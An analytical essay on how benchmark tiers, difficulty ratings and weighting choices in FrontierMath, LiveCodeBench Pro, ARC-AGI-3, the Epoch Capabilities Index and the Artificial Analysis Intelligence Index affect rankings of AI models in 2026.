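LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which republishes Epoch's results, listed GPT-6.1 Sol at 100 per cent in mid-October 2026, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 97.6, Claude Opus 5.5 at 95.0, GPT-6 Sol at 90.0 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8. Scores on one tier can't establish a reversal, but a small difference on the other tiers could produce one, because GPT-6.1 Sol is only one problem ahead of Astra. To overtake it, Astra would have to solve two more problems than GPT-6.1 Sol in Tiers 1–3 under a pooled count, or seven more (2.5 percentage points) under equal weights. If only Tier 4 counted, GPT-6.1 Sol would stay ahead regardless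 of the other tiers.

A bigger change came from the problems themselves. In June 2026 Epoch corrected or removed 42 per cent of them, including 19 of the original 50 in Tier 4. GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 39.6 per cent on the old Tier 4 in April, which is 19 of 48 private problems. If all the faulty problems were private and no model could match a wrong answer key, only 29 sound problems were left, and GPT-5.5 Pro had solved about 66 per cent of those. On the corrected tier the ordinary GPT-5.5 reached about 75 per cent, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. So most of that jump could be due to the repairs. (LLM Reference still lists the 39.6 in the same table as scores on the corrected problems, where it looks like a much weaker result than it was.)

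### How much 41 problems can tell

For a model that solves 90 per cent of problems in the long run, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points on Tiers 1–3 and 4.7 on Tier 4. A pooled score would have a standard error of 1.7 points, and an equally weighted average of the two scores 2.5. Giving extra weight to a small hard tier therefore makes the overall score noisier.

All the models face the same problems, so the best way to compare two of them is to look at the problems that only one solved. GPT-6.1 Sol solved every problem and Fable 5.1 missed five, so all five of these favour GPT-6.1 Sol. Two equally good models would produce a split that lopsided about 6 per cent of the time, which just misses the usual 5 per cent standard. By this test, none of the four models behind GPT-6.1 Sol is clearly worse than it. The sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, missed eight problems, and the chance of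 a split that lopsided between equally good models is below 1 per cent. The test is slightly less reliable than these figures suggest, because LLM Reference lists each model's best result from several settings. Astra's best result came at medium effort, as one would expect if differences between settings were mostly luck when scores are near the maximum.

Older results show the same noise at lower scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, one in the web app and one on Epoch's own software. Each run solved six problems, including two that the other missed, for a combined total of eight.

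OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of those 28 and 55 per cent of the 20 that Epoch had held back. If the 28 problems had leaked into training, one would expect the model to do better on them. Even a 30-point gap is not statistically significant with so few problems (an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07), so it isn't good evidence of anything.

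### LiveCodeBench Pro: tiers from human contests

LiveCodeBench Pro takes its problems from programming contests, mainly on the site Codeforces, and had 584 problems in April 2025. After a contest, Codeforces gives each problem a rating, defined so that a contestant with the same rating has an even chance of solving it. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) labels problems easy up to a rating of 2000, medium up to 3000 and hard above that. The labels therefore estimate difficulty from people's results and are fixed before any model takes the test.

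Alongside the tier scores, Zheng and colleagues give each model a rating r on the human scale. They assume that the chance of solving a problem rated d is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

LiveCodeBench Pro's rating method is the Rasch model on a different scale, with one Rasch unit equal to about 174 rating points. It also assumes the same bell-shaped prior for every model. LiveCodeBench Pro argues that a model that solves many easy problems will be rated below one that solves fewer but harder problems, even if their pass rates are identical. As with any Rasch estimate, this can happen only if the two models attempted different problems.

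The rating is useful when problems differ in difficulty. The model o4-mini-high solved 75 per cent of problems that use a technique called two pointers and 37 per cent of those that use a data structure called a segment tree. But the segment-tree problems were on average about 850 points harder, and the model's rating on them was 2495, compared with 1923 on the two-pointers problems.

The June 2025 LiveCodeBench Pro scores are out of date, but they include two models whose order changes between tiers. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 70.4 per cent of the easy problems and 25.4 per cent of the medium ones, while o3-mini solved 77.5 and 16.9 per cent. Neither solved any hard problems. The percentages are consistent with 71 problems per tier, which puts Gemini ahead by 68 problems to 67 when the easy and medium tiers are pooled. Gemini also leads when the tiers are weighted equally.

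One problem can't explain the 215-point gap between their ratings, 1992 and 1777. In a stranger case, DeepSeek V3 0324 matched GPT-4.1 mini on medium problems and beat it on easy ones, yet has a lower rating, 984 to 1006. The rating formula could not produce that order from these answers. Zheng and colleagues compute ratings for the Codeforces part of the benchmark, so the ratings and percentages presumably rest on different sets of problems. If so, the change in order would come from the choice of problems, not from extra credit for harder ones.

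### Floors and ceilings

Every model in that table scored zero on the hard tier, so giving the tier 90 per cent of the weight would have divided all the totals by the same factor and left the ranking unchanged.

The rating formula shows how this happens. Take two systems rated 1800 and 2100. On a problem rated 1950, their chances of success are 30 and 70 per cent, so a few dozen such problems will usually tell them apart. On a problem rated 1000, the chances are 99.0 and 99.8 per cent, and on one rated 3200 they are 0.03 and 0.18 per cent. The difference in skill is the same in all three cases, but it has little effect on the results for very easy or very hard problems. The stronger system is six times as likely to solve the hardest problem, but it would still solve only about one in several hundred problems of that difficulty.

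By early 2026 the hard tier had begun to move. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists GPT-5.2 at 96.6, 75 and 5.9 per cent on the problems from the first quarter of 2025, evidently for easy, medium and hard. The percentages in its table fit 89 easy, 60 medium and 17 hard problems, with some entries averaged over eight runs. If so, 5.9 per cent is one hard problem. The last two columns below follow from those counts:

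| Entry, by score on easy problems | Easy | Medium | Hard | All problems pooled | Equal tier weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (GPT-5.2) | 96.6 | 75.0 | 5.9 | 79.5 | 59.2 |
| Second | 94.4 | 70.0 | 5.9 | 76.5 | 56.8 |
| Third | 91.0 | 45.2 | 2.2 | 65.4 | 46.1 |
| Fourth | 89.7 | 48.1 | 0 | 65.5 | 45.9 |

GPT-5.2 scores at least as high as the second entry in every tier, and the second scores at least as high as all the rest, so no tier weights can change the top two. The order of the third and fourth entries does depend on the weights. The fourth leads by a quarter of a problem when problems are pooled, but the third leads when tiers count equally or when only hard problems count. The third entry's lead in the hard tier is only three successes in 136 attempts.

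Four open models that Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, compared on the next quarter's problems show no reversal at all between the easy and medium tiers:

| | Easy | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 87.0 | 27.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 81.7 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 81.1 | 17.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 54.5 | 3.5 |

The zero scores of 2025 no longer show a limit of AI, and GPT-5.2's one solved hard problem understates what systems can do now, because GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at a rating of 2887, compared with 2116 for the best model in June 2025. The formula gives it about a one in three chance of solving a problem rated 3000 and about one in seven at 3200. Nemotron-Cascade-2, a fairly small model, solved 10 of the 12 problems from the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, the main university programming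 contest.

### ARC-AGI-3: levels merged into one score

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games, or environments, which an AI system has to work out without instructions. Of these, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private for testing commercial models, and 55 are fully private for a competition. The designers set the order of the levels in each game. The first level is a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. About ten members of the public tried each environment, and at least two had to finish it.

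*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the benchmark's technical report, weights each level by its number. In its five-level example, the weights rise from 1/15 of the environment's score for the first level to 5/15 for the last. The report requires at least six levels per environment, and the public environments have six to ten. In a six-level environment, the first level counts for 1/21 (4.8 per cent) and the last for 6/21 (28.6 per cent). The total score is the unweighted average of the environment scores.

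The score for a level is the square of h/a, where h is the number of actions a typical successful human player needed and a is the number the system took. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. The maximum for a level is 115 per cent, so a system can make up for inefficient play on one level by beating the human count on another. (The report's equation caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow 132 per cent, but its text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 115.) An environment's score can't exceed the combined weight of the levels completed.

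A player has to finish each level of an environment to reach the next. If two systems both play at human speed, the one that gets further in an environment has completed every level the other has, so level weights can't reverse their order there. They can reverse the order across environments, because increasing weights favour completing many levels in a few games over completing a few levels in many. Suppose one system completes three of six levels in each of two games, and another completes five in the first game and none in the second. The first system has finished more levels, six to five, but it scores 28.6 per cent and the second scores 35.7 per cent.

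Squaring efficiency can affect rankings more than the weights do. A system that finishes all six levels but takes twice as many actions as a human scores 25 per cent, while one that finishes only three levels at human speed scores 28.6 per cent. Without squaring, the first system would score 50 per cent. The report defends squaring as a penalty for brute force, which is a reasonable aim, but a reader who mistakes the score for a completion rate will wrongly conclude that the second system finished more of the game.

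When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, every model scored close to zero. The Decoder reported 0.37 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26 for GPT-5.4 and 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.6. The April technical report lists Opus 4.6 first with 0.50, then Gemini with 0.40 and GPT-5.4 with 0.20. Completing one tutorial level at human speed adds about 0.09 points to the average over 55 environments, so the gap between first and third place at launch was less than two tutorial levels.

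The scoring rule changed in between. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the human baseline moved from the second-best player to the median player and the maximum score for a level rose from 100 to 115 per cent. Neither change can lower a score, but GPT-5.4's score fell, so at least part of the reshuffle must have another cause, such as new runs or different settings.

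Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 99.9 per cent for Astra, so close to the maximum that the level weights hardly matter.

The result depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. Across six effort settings, Astra scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent with a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between turns, and between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness, which keeps only the notes that the model selects to carry forward. The same environments were too easy to separate the effort settings with the first harness but separated them widely with the standard one.

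### What people find hard and what models find hard

Human difficulty labels are useful for weighting models' scores only if the same problems are hard for models. This is broadly the case, as every model in the June 2025 table did better on easy problems than on medium ones. Within a tier, though, a model could score worse on problems that people find easier. Zheng and colleagues found that o4-mini-high performed above the level of a human grandmaster on only three topics (segment trees, dynamic programming and combinatorics), which are the three with the highest average difficulty for people. Most models did badly on greedy and ad-hoc problems, which have some of the lowest human difficulty ratings but depend on spotting something new.

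The match can also change over time. o4-mini-high's rating fell from above 2300 on earlier contests to around 1900 on more recent ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that contest organisers may have started choosing problems that current models find hard, to discourage cheating. The human difficulty ratings would not reveal such a change.

On FrontierMath, Claude Fable 5 scored 87 per cent on Tiers 1–3 and 88 per cent on Tier 4. Tier 4 is small enough that the real gap could be several points in either direction, but the step up to research-level mathematics seems to have made little difference for this model. If so, giving Tier 4 extra weight rewards solutions to problems that are harder for people but not for the model, which may be exactly what a mathematician wants.

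The level number in ARC-AGI-3 is only a rough guide to difficulty, even for people. In the environment cd82, eight of eleven players finished all six levels and the other three never got past level 3. Everyone who reached the last three levels completed them, yet those levels carry 71 per cent of the weight. The players who got that far may simply have been better. In lf52, by contrast, only four of the eight players who reached the tenth and last level completed it, so the most heavily weighted level was hard even for those who reached it.

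### Separate scores or one number

Separate scores let readers apply their own weights and then use the break-even calculation to check whether the choice matters. They also show when a tier has hit the floor or ceiling. ARC-AGI-3 similarly argues for scoring each level separately, because a single count of actions for a whole environment would hide where the system is weak. Separate scores are particularly useful for FrontierMath, because its 41 research problems would have little effect on a score pooled with the 285 others.

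The case for a single score is partly practical. ARC Prize is offering two million dollars in its 2026 competitions, and a competition needs a rule for deciding who won. Setting the rule in advance also prevents developers from choosing afterwards which tier to advertise. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 in the opening paragraph without saying there that the score is based on 41 problems. Combining tiers in proportion to their size also reduces random error. A rating that adjusts for difficulty can, within limits, compare models tested on different problems, which matters for a benchmark that keeps adding new ones.

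A benchmark can publish both an overall rating and results for each difficulty tier. Only because LiveCodeBench Pro does so can readers see that DeepSeek V3 0324 did at least as well as GPT-4.1 mini on every tier but received a lower rating.

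## Difficulty estimated from results: the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a composite index run by Epoch AI, estimates difficulty from AI models' own results, whereas LiveCodeBench Pro takes its difficulty ratings from human contestants. The ECI rates whole benchmarks, not single questions. It covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Few models have been tested on most of them, so the index has to compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind funded and helped to write.

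### The formula

The index predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

score = σ(α_b[C_m − D_b])

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). This is the two-parameter model of item response theory, with a benchmark in place of an item and a percentage in place of a right or wrong answer. C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model should score 50 per cent, and the slope α_b corresponds to an item's discrimination.

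Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, a model needs to gain about 35 points of capability to raise its score from 20 to 80 per cent. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, it needs only about 13.

The benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These anchors don't affect the ranking, because they only shift and stretch the whole scale.

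The sizes of the gaps are more doubtful. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that modelling assumptions determine the index's intervals, as they do for IQ. One of Ho and colleagues' checks supports this. They replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 per cent, which fitted the data about equally well (an R² of 0.868, against 0.864), even though the two curves space models differently near the ends.

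### Linking models that took different tests

Suppose that three invented models have taken an easy benchmark, a hard one or both, and that both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Plain average | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 80% | not tested | 80% | 13.9 |
| Model Q | 90% | 30% | 60% | 22.0 |
| Model R | not tested | 40% | 40% | 26.4 |

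The last column counts points above the easy benchmark's difficulty. Turning the formula round gives

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

so Q is 22.0 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 8.5 below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore 30.4 points harder. R is 4.1 points below the hard benchmark's difficulty, which puts it 26.4 above the easy one's. The order by capability is the exact opposite of the order by plain average.

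R and P have no test in common, so they can only be compared through Q. Q beat P on the easy benchmark and R beat Q on the hard one, so on a single scale of capability R comes first whatever the slopes are. But Q's results can also change the order of the other two. If Q had scored more than 60 per cent on the hard benchmark, that benchmark would have looked easier, and P would have ranked above R with the same answers from both.

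With real data, many models provide such links at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A model enters the current index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent. A plain average means little when models have taken different tests. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini at medium effort, with an ECI of 142, scored 78 per cent on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and 19 per cent on FrontierMath.

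### How much each benchmark counts

The index's weights follow from its fitting method and are not set by hand. Ho and colleagues chose the values that minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A percentage point above or below the prediction therefore moves a model's estimate in proportion to αμ(1 − μ), where α is the benchmark's slope and μ is the predicted score. If the slopes are equal, a point on a benchmark with a predicted score of 95 per cent counts about a fifth as much as a point on one with a predicted score of 50 per cent. Benchmarks that are saturated or far too hard for a model thus automatically count for less in its estimate.

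Epoch AI says that performance on harder benchmarks is more informative about general capability. That holds only for strong models, because a test is most informative when its difficulty is close to the model's own level.

The weights also depend on what counts as one benchmark. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers would stay the same. The index already counts FrontierMath as two benchmarks, one of which is its small Tier 4.

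In November 2026 Epoch moved the index to a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as one reason for the change. The new version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives noisier benchmarks less influence.

The change created a problem with perfect scores. A score now influences the estimate through its log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)), which are infinite at 100 per cent, so Epoch counts a perfect score as 99.9 per cent. Tim H (2026) criticises the index on this point in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The choice of cutoff could matter on FrontierMath Tier 4, where a single problem separates a score of 100 per cent from one of 97.6. The difference in log-odds is 3.2 if the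 perfect score counts as 99.9 per cent, but only 0.9 if it counts as 99. The effect on the index is smaller if the formula already predicts a very high score for the model, and other benchmarks dilute it further.

### What the Rosetta Stone paper tested

Ho and colleagues estimated that the most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 on the paper's scale. To check their results, they dropped random sets of benchmarks and refitted their statistical model 100 times. The median estimate was 0.54, and 95 per cent of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Using a different benchmark as the anchor hardly changed the estimates. Including models with fewer scores also gave similar results overall, but more models' estimated capabilities looked implausibly high or low.

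This is good evidence for the trend but rather weak evidence for the ranking. The ten best models lay within about 0.2 units of one another. Grok 4 and o3 tied at 2.51, and o4-mini scored 2.47. A trend over several years could easily hold even if models that close together were completely reordered. The paper doesn't report how often the refits changed the leader, but it does report that the fit is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks.

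The researchers also checked for signs that developers had optimised their models for well-known tests. They estimated capabilities once from nine benchmarks on which major developers had published results and once from ten on which those developers had not. Estimates from the first group were on average 0.12 units higher, or about a fifth of a year's progress at the paper's own rate (the paper says a sixth). Random splits of the benchmarks often produced a gap that large, with an average p-value of 0.22, so there is no clear sign of a general bias. The ranking would change only if some developers' models gained more than others', and an average over all models can't rule that out.

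### Models that change places

Most models lack scores on many of the 41 benchmarks, so it is hard to compare the index with a plain average. A fairer way to test the effect of weighting is to change which benchmarks count. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes versions of the index for mathematics and software engineering. They keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but estimate capability only from the benchmarks in one field, in effect giving the others a weight of zero.

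Two leading models change order between the general index and its software version. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on the software version. Astra also set a record of 170 on the mathematics version, so a programmer and a mathematician could reasonably choose different models.

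Gaps of two or three points may also be noise. In Epoch AI's figures from before the Bayesian change, o3 scored 147.1 (90 per cent interval 145.3 to 148.5) and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). Overlapping intervals don't settle whether one model is better, because errors in the benchmarks' estimated difficulties can affect both models together. In the Bayesian version, each simulated set of plausible values includes a capability value for both models, so the two can be compared directly by counting how often each is ahead.

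In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174. This is eight points above Astra's earlier score, but the change of method makes the two figures hard to compare exactly.

### One ability or several

Astra and Fable 5.1 can change places because models have different strengths, while the formula gives each model a single capability value. The worked example also depends on this simplification. If the easy benchmark tested image understanding and the hard one tested programming, R's success at programming would be little evidence that it could beat P on images. Replacing Q with a programming specialist would also make the hard benchmark look easier than it is and lower R's estimate. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their field.

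Ho and colleagues found signs of specialisation by comparing actual scores with predicted ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for such patterns with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for the most variation among models. The first component captures about half the variance. Its listed weights are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30, so it resembles general capability. The second component gives positive weights to tests of carrying out tasks on a computer and negative weights to video understanding, visual physics and FrontierMath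 Tier 4. The five models that score highest on it are all Claude models, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. This second component is only borderline significant, but it matches the later split between Fable 5.1 and Astra quite well.

Epoch AI defends using a single number by arguing that the general component is much larger than anything else in the data. It found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. Another passage on the same page swaps these last two figures, but this version is more plausible. The median correlation between a benchmark and the index was 0.90, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96, though some agreement is inevitable because each benchmark is part of the index. Ho and colleagues' formula also predicted scores well on benchmarks with more than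 40 scores, with an average R² of 0.81.

These figures justify using the index to compare models of different generations, but they are weaker evidence that it can compare models released in the same month. As Epoch notes, almost any benchmark will rank models from 2019 and 2025 the same way, which raises the correlations, and benchmarks that cover only recent models might disagree more. Half the variance also remains unexplained. The principal component analysis filled in missing scores from similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

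The reason for the general component is also unclear. One underlying ability may improve everything, or developers may be working on many separate skills because customers want them all. Both would produce similar correlations today, but in the second case a developer could change its priorities and produce a model that the index describes badly. Epoch's analysis treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the second explanation.

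Human test-takers fit a single scale much worse than models do. Most people get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI and score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single difficulty scale can produce both patterns. In 2026 researchers outside Epoch therefore extended the index to four abilities: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks), and legacy question answering. They also added nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts. On data up to August 2026, the leading models were above every human group in science, but in fluid intelligence they were below every group except average people.

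The four-ability version predicted left-out scores far better than the single-ability version did. Some of that improvement probably comes from the human groups, so it is weaker evidence that models alone need four scales. The data were also sparse, with scores for only 6 per cent of the possible combinations. To identify the abilities, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases usually improve on old ones. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. Ranking models on four scores also requires deciding how much each ability should count.

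## The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and its revisions in 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, decides by hand how much each ability counts in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmark results with a published weight for every test. The company released five numbered versions of the index between January and October 2026, and some models changed places from one version to the next. Few of these changes were rank reversals in the strict sense, because the tests usually changed along with the weights. Rescaled ratings, regraded answers and newly released models can also move a model up or down.

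### Five versions in ten months

Version 4.0, a large revision, came out at the start of 2026. VentureBeat reported that it dropped three tests that AI companies had long cited in their marketing. The table is based on the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Its last column gives the percentage weights for the agents, coding, science and general categories, in that order.

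| Version | Tests added | Tests removed | Category weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, January | GDPval-AA (professional tasks), AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge), CritPt (research-level physics) | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | 25/25/25/25 |
| 4.1, June | GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work in a computer terminal), τ³-Banking (customer support) | IFBench (following instructions) and the predecessors of the three new tests | 34/24/24/18 |
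| 4.2, 4 September | AA-Briefcase (long office projects), GDP.pdf (long professional documents) | GPQA Diamond | 30/20/20/30 |
| 4.3, September | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA (business software) | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | unchanged |
| 5.0, 27 October | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to open-source software), Terminal-Bench-Science (research workflows), HLE-Diamond (expert questions), CritPt v2 hard subset | GDPval-AA, SciCode (scientific programming), AA-LCR (long documents), Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt | 25/25/25/25 |

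The category weights are a poor guide to how much each test counts. Version 5 raised the weight of the science category from 20 to 25 per cent, but it also changed the tests in that category. Humanity's Last Exam was a science test, but its successor, HLE-Diamond, is in the general category. CritPt is the only test in both the old and new science categories, and its weight stayed at 10 per cent.

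Version 4.2 heavily reweighted the index, cutting GDPval-AA from 20 to 10 per cent and τ³-Banking from 14 to 5, and raising CritPt from 6 to 10. Version 4.3 replaced two tests but changed no weights. In version 5, GDP.pdf fell from 10 to 5 per cent, and the other surviving tests kept their weights. New and replacement tests made up exactly half of the total weight, so version 5 changed the tests far more than their weights.

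GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase produce Elo ratings, which come from comparing systems in pairs, so Artificial Analysis rescales them before including them in the weighted sum. For AA-Briefcase, it subtracts 500 from a model's rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. With a weight of 15 per cent, 100 rating points are worth 0.75 points on the index. Because the range is fixed, adding a new model can't stretch the scale and reorder the others, as adding the third system did in the min–max example. Raising every rating by the same amount can't reorder them either, unless some reach the upper limit. Spreading the ratings further apart would give the test more effective weight. When the company refitted both sets of ratings in September, the order within each test stayed largely the same, but the index totals may still have shifted slightly.

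In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade three of the tests and updated τ³-Banking. Most scores moved by less than a point, and the same models stayed at the top. However, Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, which could matter when scores are close. In July, three points separated the first and third models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

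### GPT-6 Astra's rise in September

When GPT-6 Astra debuted on 3 September, Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 61, as quoted by Simon Willison (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra*. That matched its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but was five points below Claude Fable 5.1 and also behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. A day later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.2 and placed Astra second, behind Fable 5.1 and four points ahead of Sol. That announcement ranks developers by their best models, so another Claude model could still have been above Astra. Under version 4.3, Artificial Analysis scored both Astra and Fable 5.1 at 53, Muse Spark 1.3 at 48 and Sol at 47.

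All four models already had scores on 3 September, so new releases can't explain the change. The new versions of the index lowered every score for which both figures are known, but by different amounts. Fable 5.1 lost 13 points, Sol lost 14 and Astra lost 8.

The comparison between Astra and Sol is the easiest to take apart. The version 4.2 announcement and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) give the differences between them on several tests, and multiplying each difference by the test's weight gives its contribution to Astra's lead in index points:

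| Astra's lead over Sol from | 3 September | Version 4.2 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | +2.0 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| GDPval-AA | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| AA-Briefcase | – | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| GDP.pdf | – | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | – | – | +1.9 |
| AutomationBench-AA | – | – | +0.4 |
| All other tests | −1.5 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Total | 0 | +4 | +6 |

The row for the other tests is the remainder, and it could be off by about a point because the totals are rounded. The calculation assumes that Astra's and Sol's results on AA-Omniscience and GDPval-AA stayed the same, and that GDPval-AA ratings use the same 2,000-point range as AA-Briefcase.

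The two tests added in version 4.2 account for only about 1.1 points of Astra's four-point lead, and new weights on AA-Omniscience and GDPval-AA account for another 0.7. The remaining two points or so came from the other tests, on which Astra moved from behind overall to slightly ahead. Reweighting probably explains much of that, because τ³-Banking and Terminal-Bench 2.1 together fell from 30 to 15 per cent of the index. But the company also dropped GPQA Diamond and regraded SciCode and AA-LCR, and the published figures don't separate these effects.

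Version 4.3 is simpler to analyse because no weights changed. Astra scored 59.1 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 39.9 for Sol and 52.0 for Fable 5.1. At the test's weight of 10 per cent, Astra gained almost two index points on Sol. It also gained 0.7 points on Fable 5.1, which helped it catch up, as did a gain of about the same size from GDP.pdf under version 4.2. Fable 5.1 kept an advantage on AA-Briefcase and SciCode. Astra and Fable 5.1 tie at 53, but the scores are rounded, so either model could be almost a point ahead.

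Muse Spark 1.3 lost at least five points relative to Astra between 3 September and version 4.3. Astra did better than Muse Spark on both tests that version 4.2 introduced, but how much the reweighting contributed cannot be determined without more of Muse Spark's component scores.

### The gap to open-weight models

An *open-weight* model is one whose parameters anyone can download. The gap between the best of these and the overall leader has varied widely, for more than one reason. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 4.1 in June, the gap was 16 points, with Claude Fable 5 at 60 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3 at 44. A month later, a new open-weight model, Kimi K3, scored 57 under the same rules and cut the gap to three points.

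The rules changed in October. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by three points under version 4.3 and by 12 under version 5, with scores of 58 and 46. Four tests account for nearly all of the 12 points. Kimi's FrontierCode score in the table comes from a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*.

| Test | Weight | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
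|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59 | 34 | 3.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46 | 25.5 | 3.1 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68 | 37 | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2 hard subset | 10% | 61 | 45 | 1.6 |
| The other five | 50% | | | about 0.5 |

These four are the new and replacement tests. On the half of the index that carried over from version 4.3, the two models are about level, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The wider gap therefore comes almost entirely from these four tests.

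Two models scored under both versions show that new releases weren't the main reason. Under version 4.3, Astra scored 53 and the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored between 42 and 47, judging by its place in the ranking. Under version 5, Astra scored 57 and GLM-5.3 scored 32. The gap between them grew from at most 11 points to 25.

杨 links the wider gap to replacing public questions with private ones and giving practical tasks more weight. If open-weight models had done well earlier because their developers trained on public questions, they would do worse on private tests. But two of the four tests, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, are public, and they account for more of the gap than the two private ones. Another possible explanation is that the tests are harder, or too new for anyone to have prepared for them.

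The figure of 12 also depends on what counts as open. Moonshot AI had not yet released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights when version 5 came out, but planned to by 4 November. Among models that people could already download, the best score was 32, which was 26 points behind the leader.

### A weight of zero for solved questions

CritPt v2 contains 70 physics problems, but version 5 of the index counts only 40 of them. Artificial Analysis left out the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts when the test launched. The company still runs and grades all 70, so in effect the 30 easiest problems have a weight of zero.

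For a model that solves all 30, the score on the full test would be

full score = (30 + 40 × hard score) / 70

Astra's 72 per cent on the hard subset would become 84 per cent on the full test, and Opus 5.5's 61 per cent would become 78, so their gap would shrink from 11 points to just over 6. Dropping the 30 solved problems widens every gap between models that solve all of them by a factor of 70/40, or 1.75. For comparing these models, that is equivalent to keeping all 70 problems and raising the test's weight from 10 to 17.5 per cent. It can't change their order on CritPt itself, because each model loses the same 30 correct answers.

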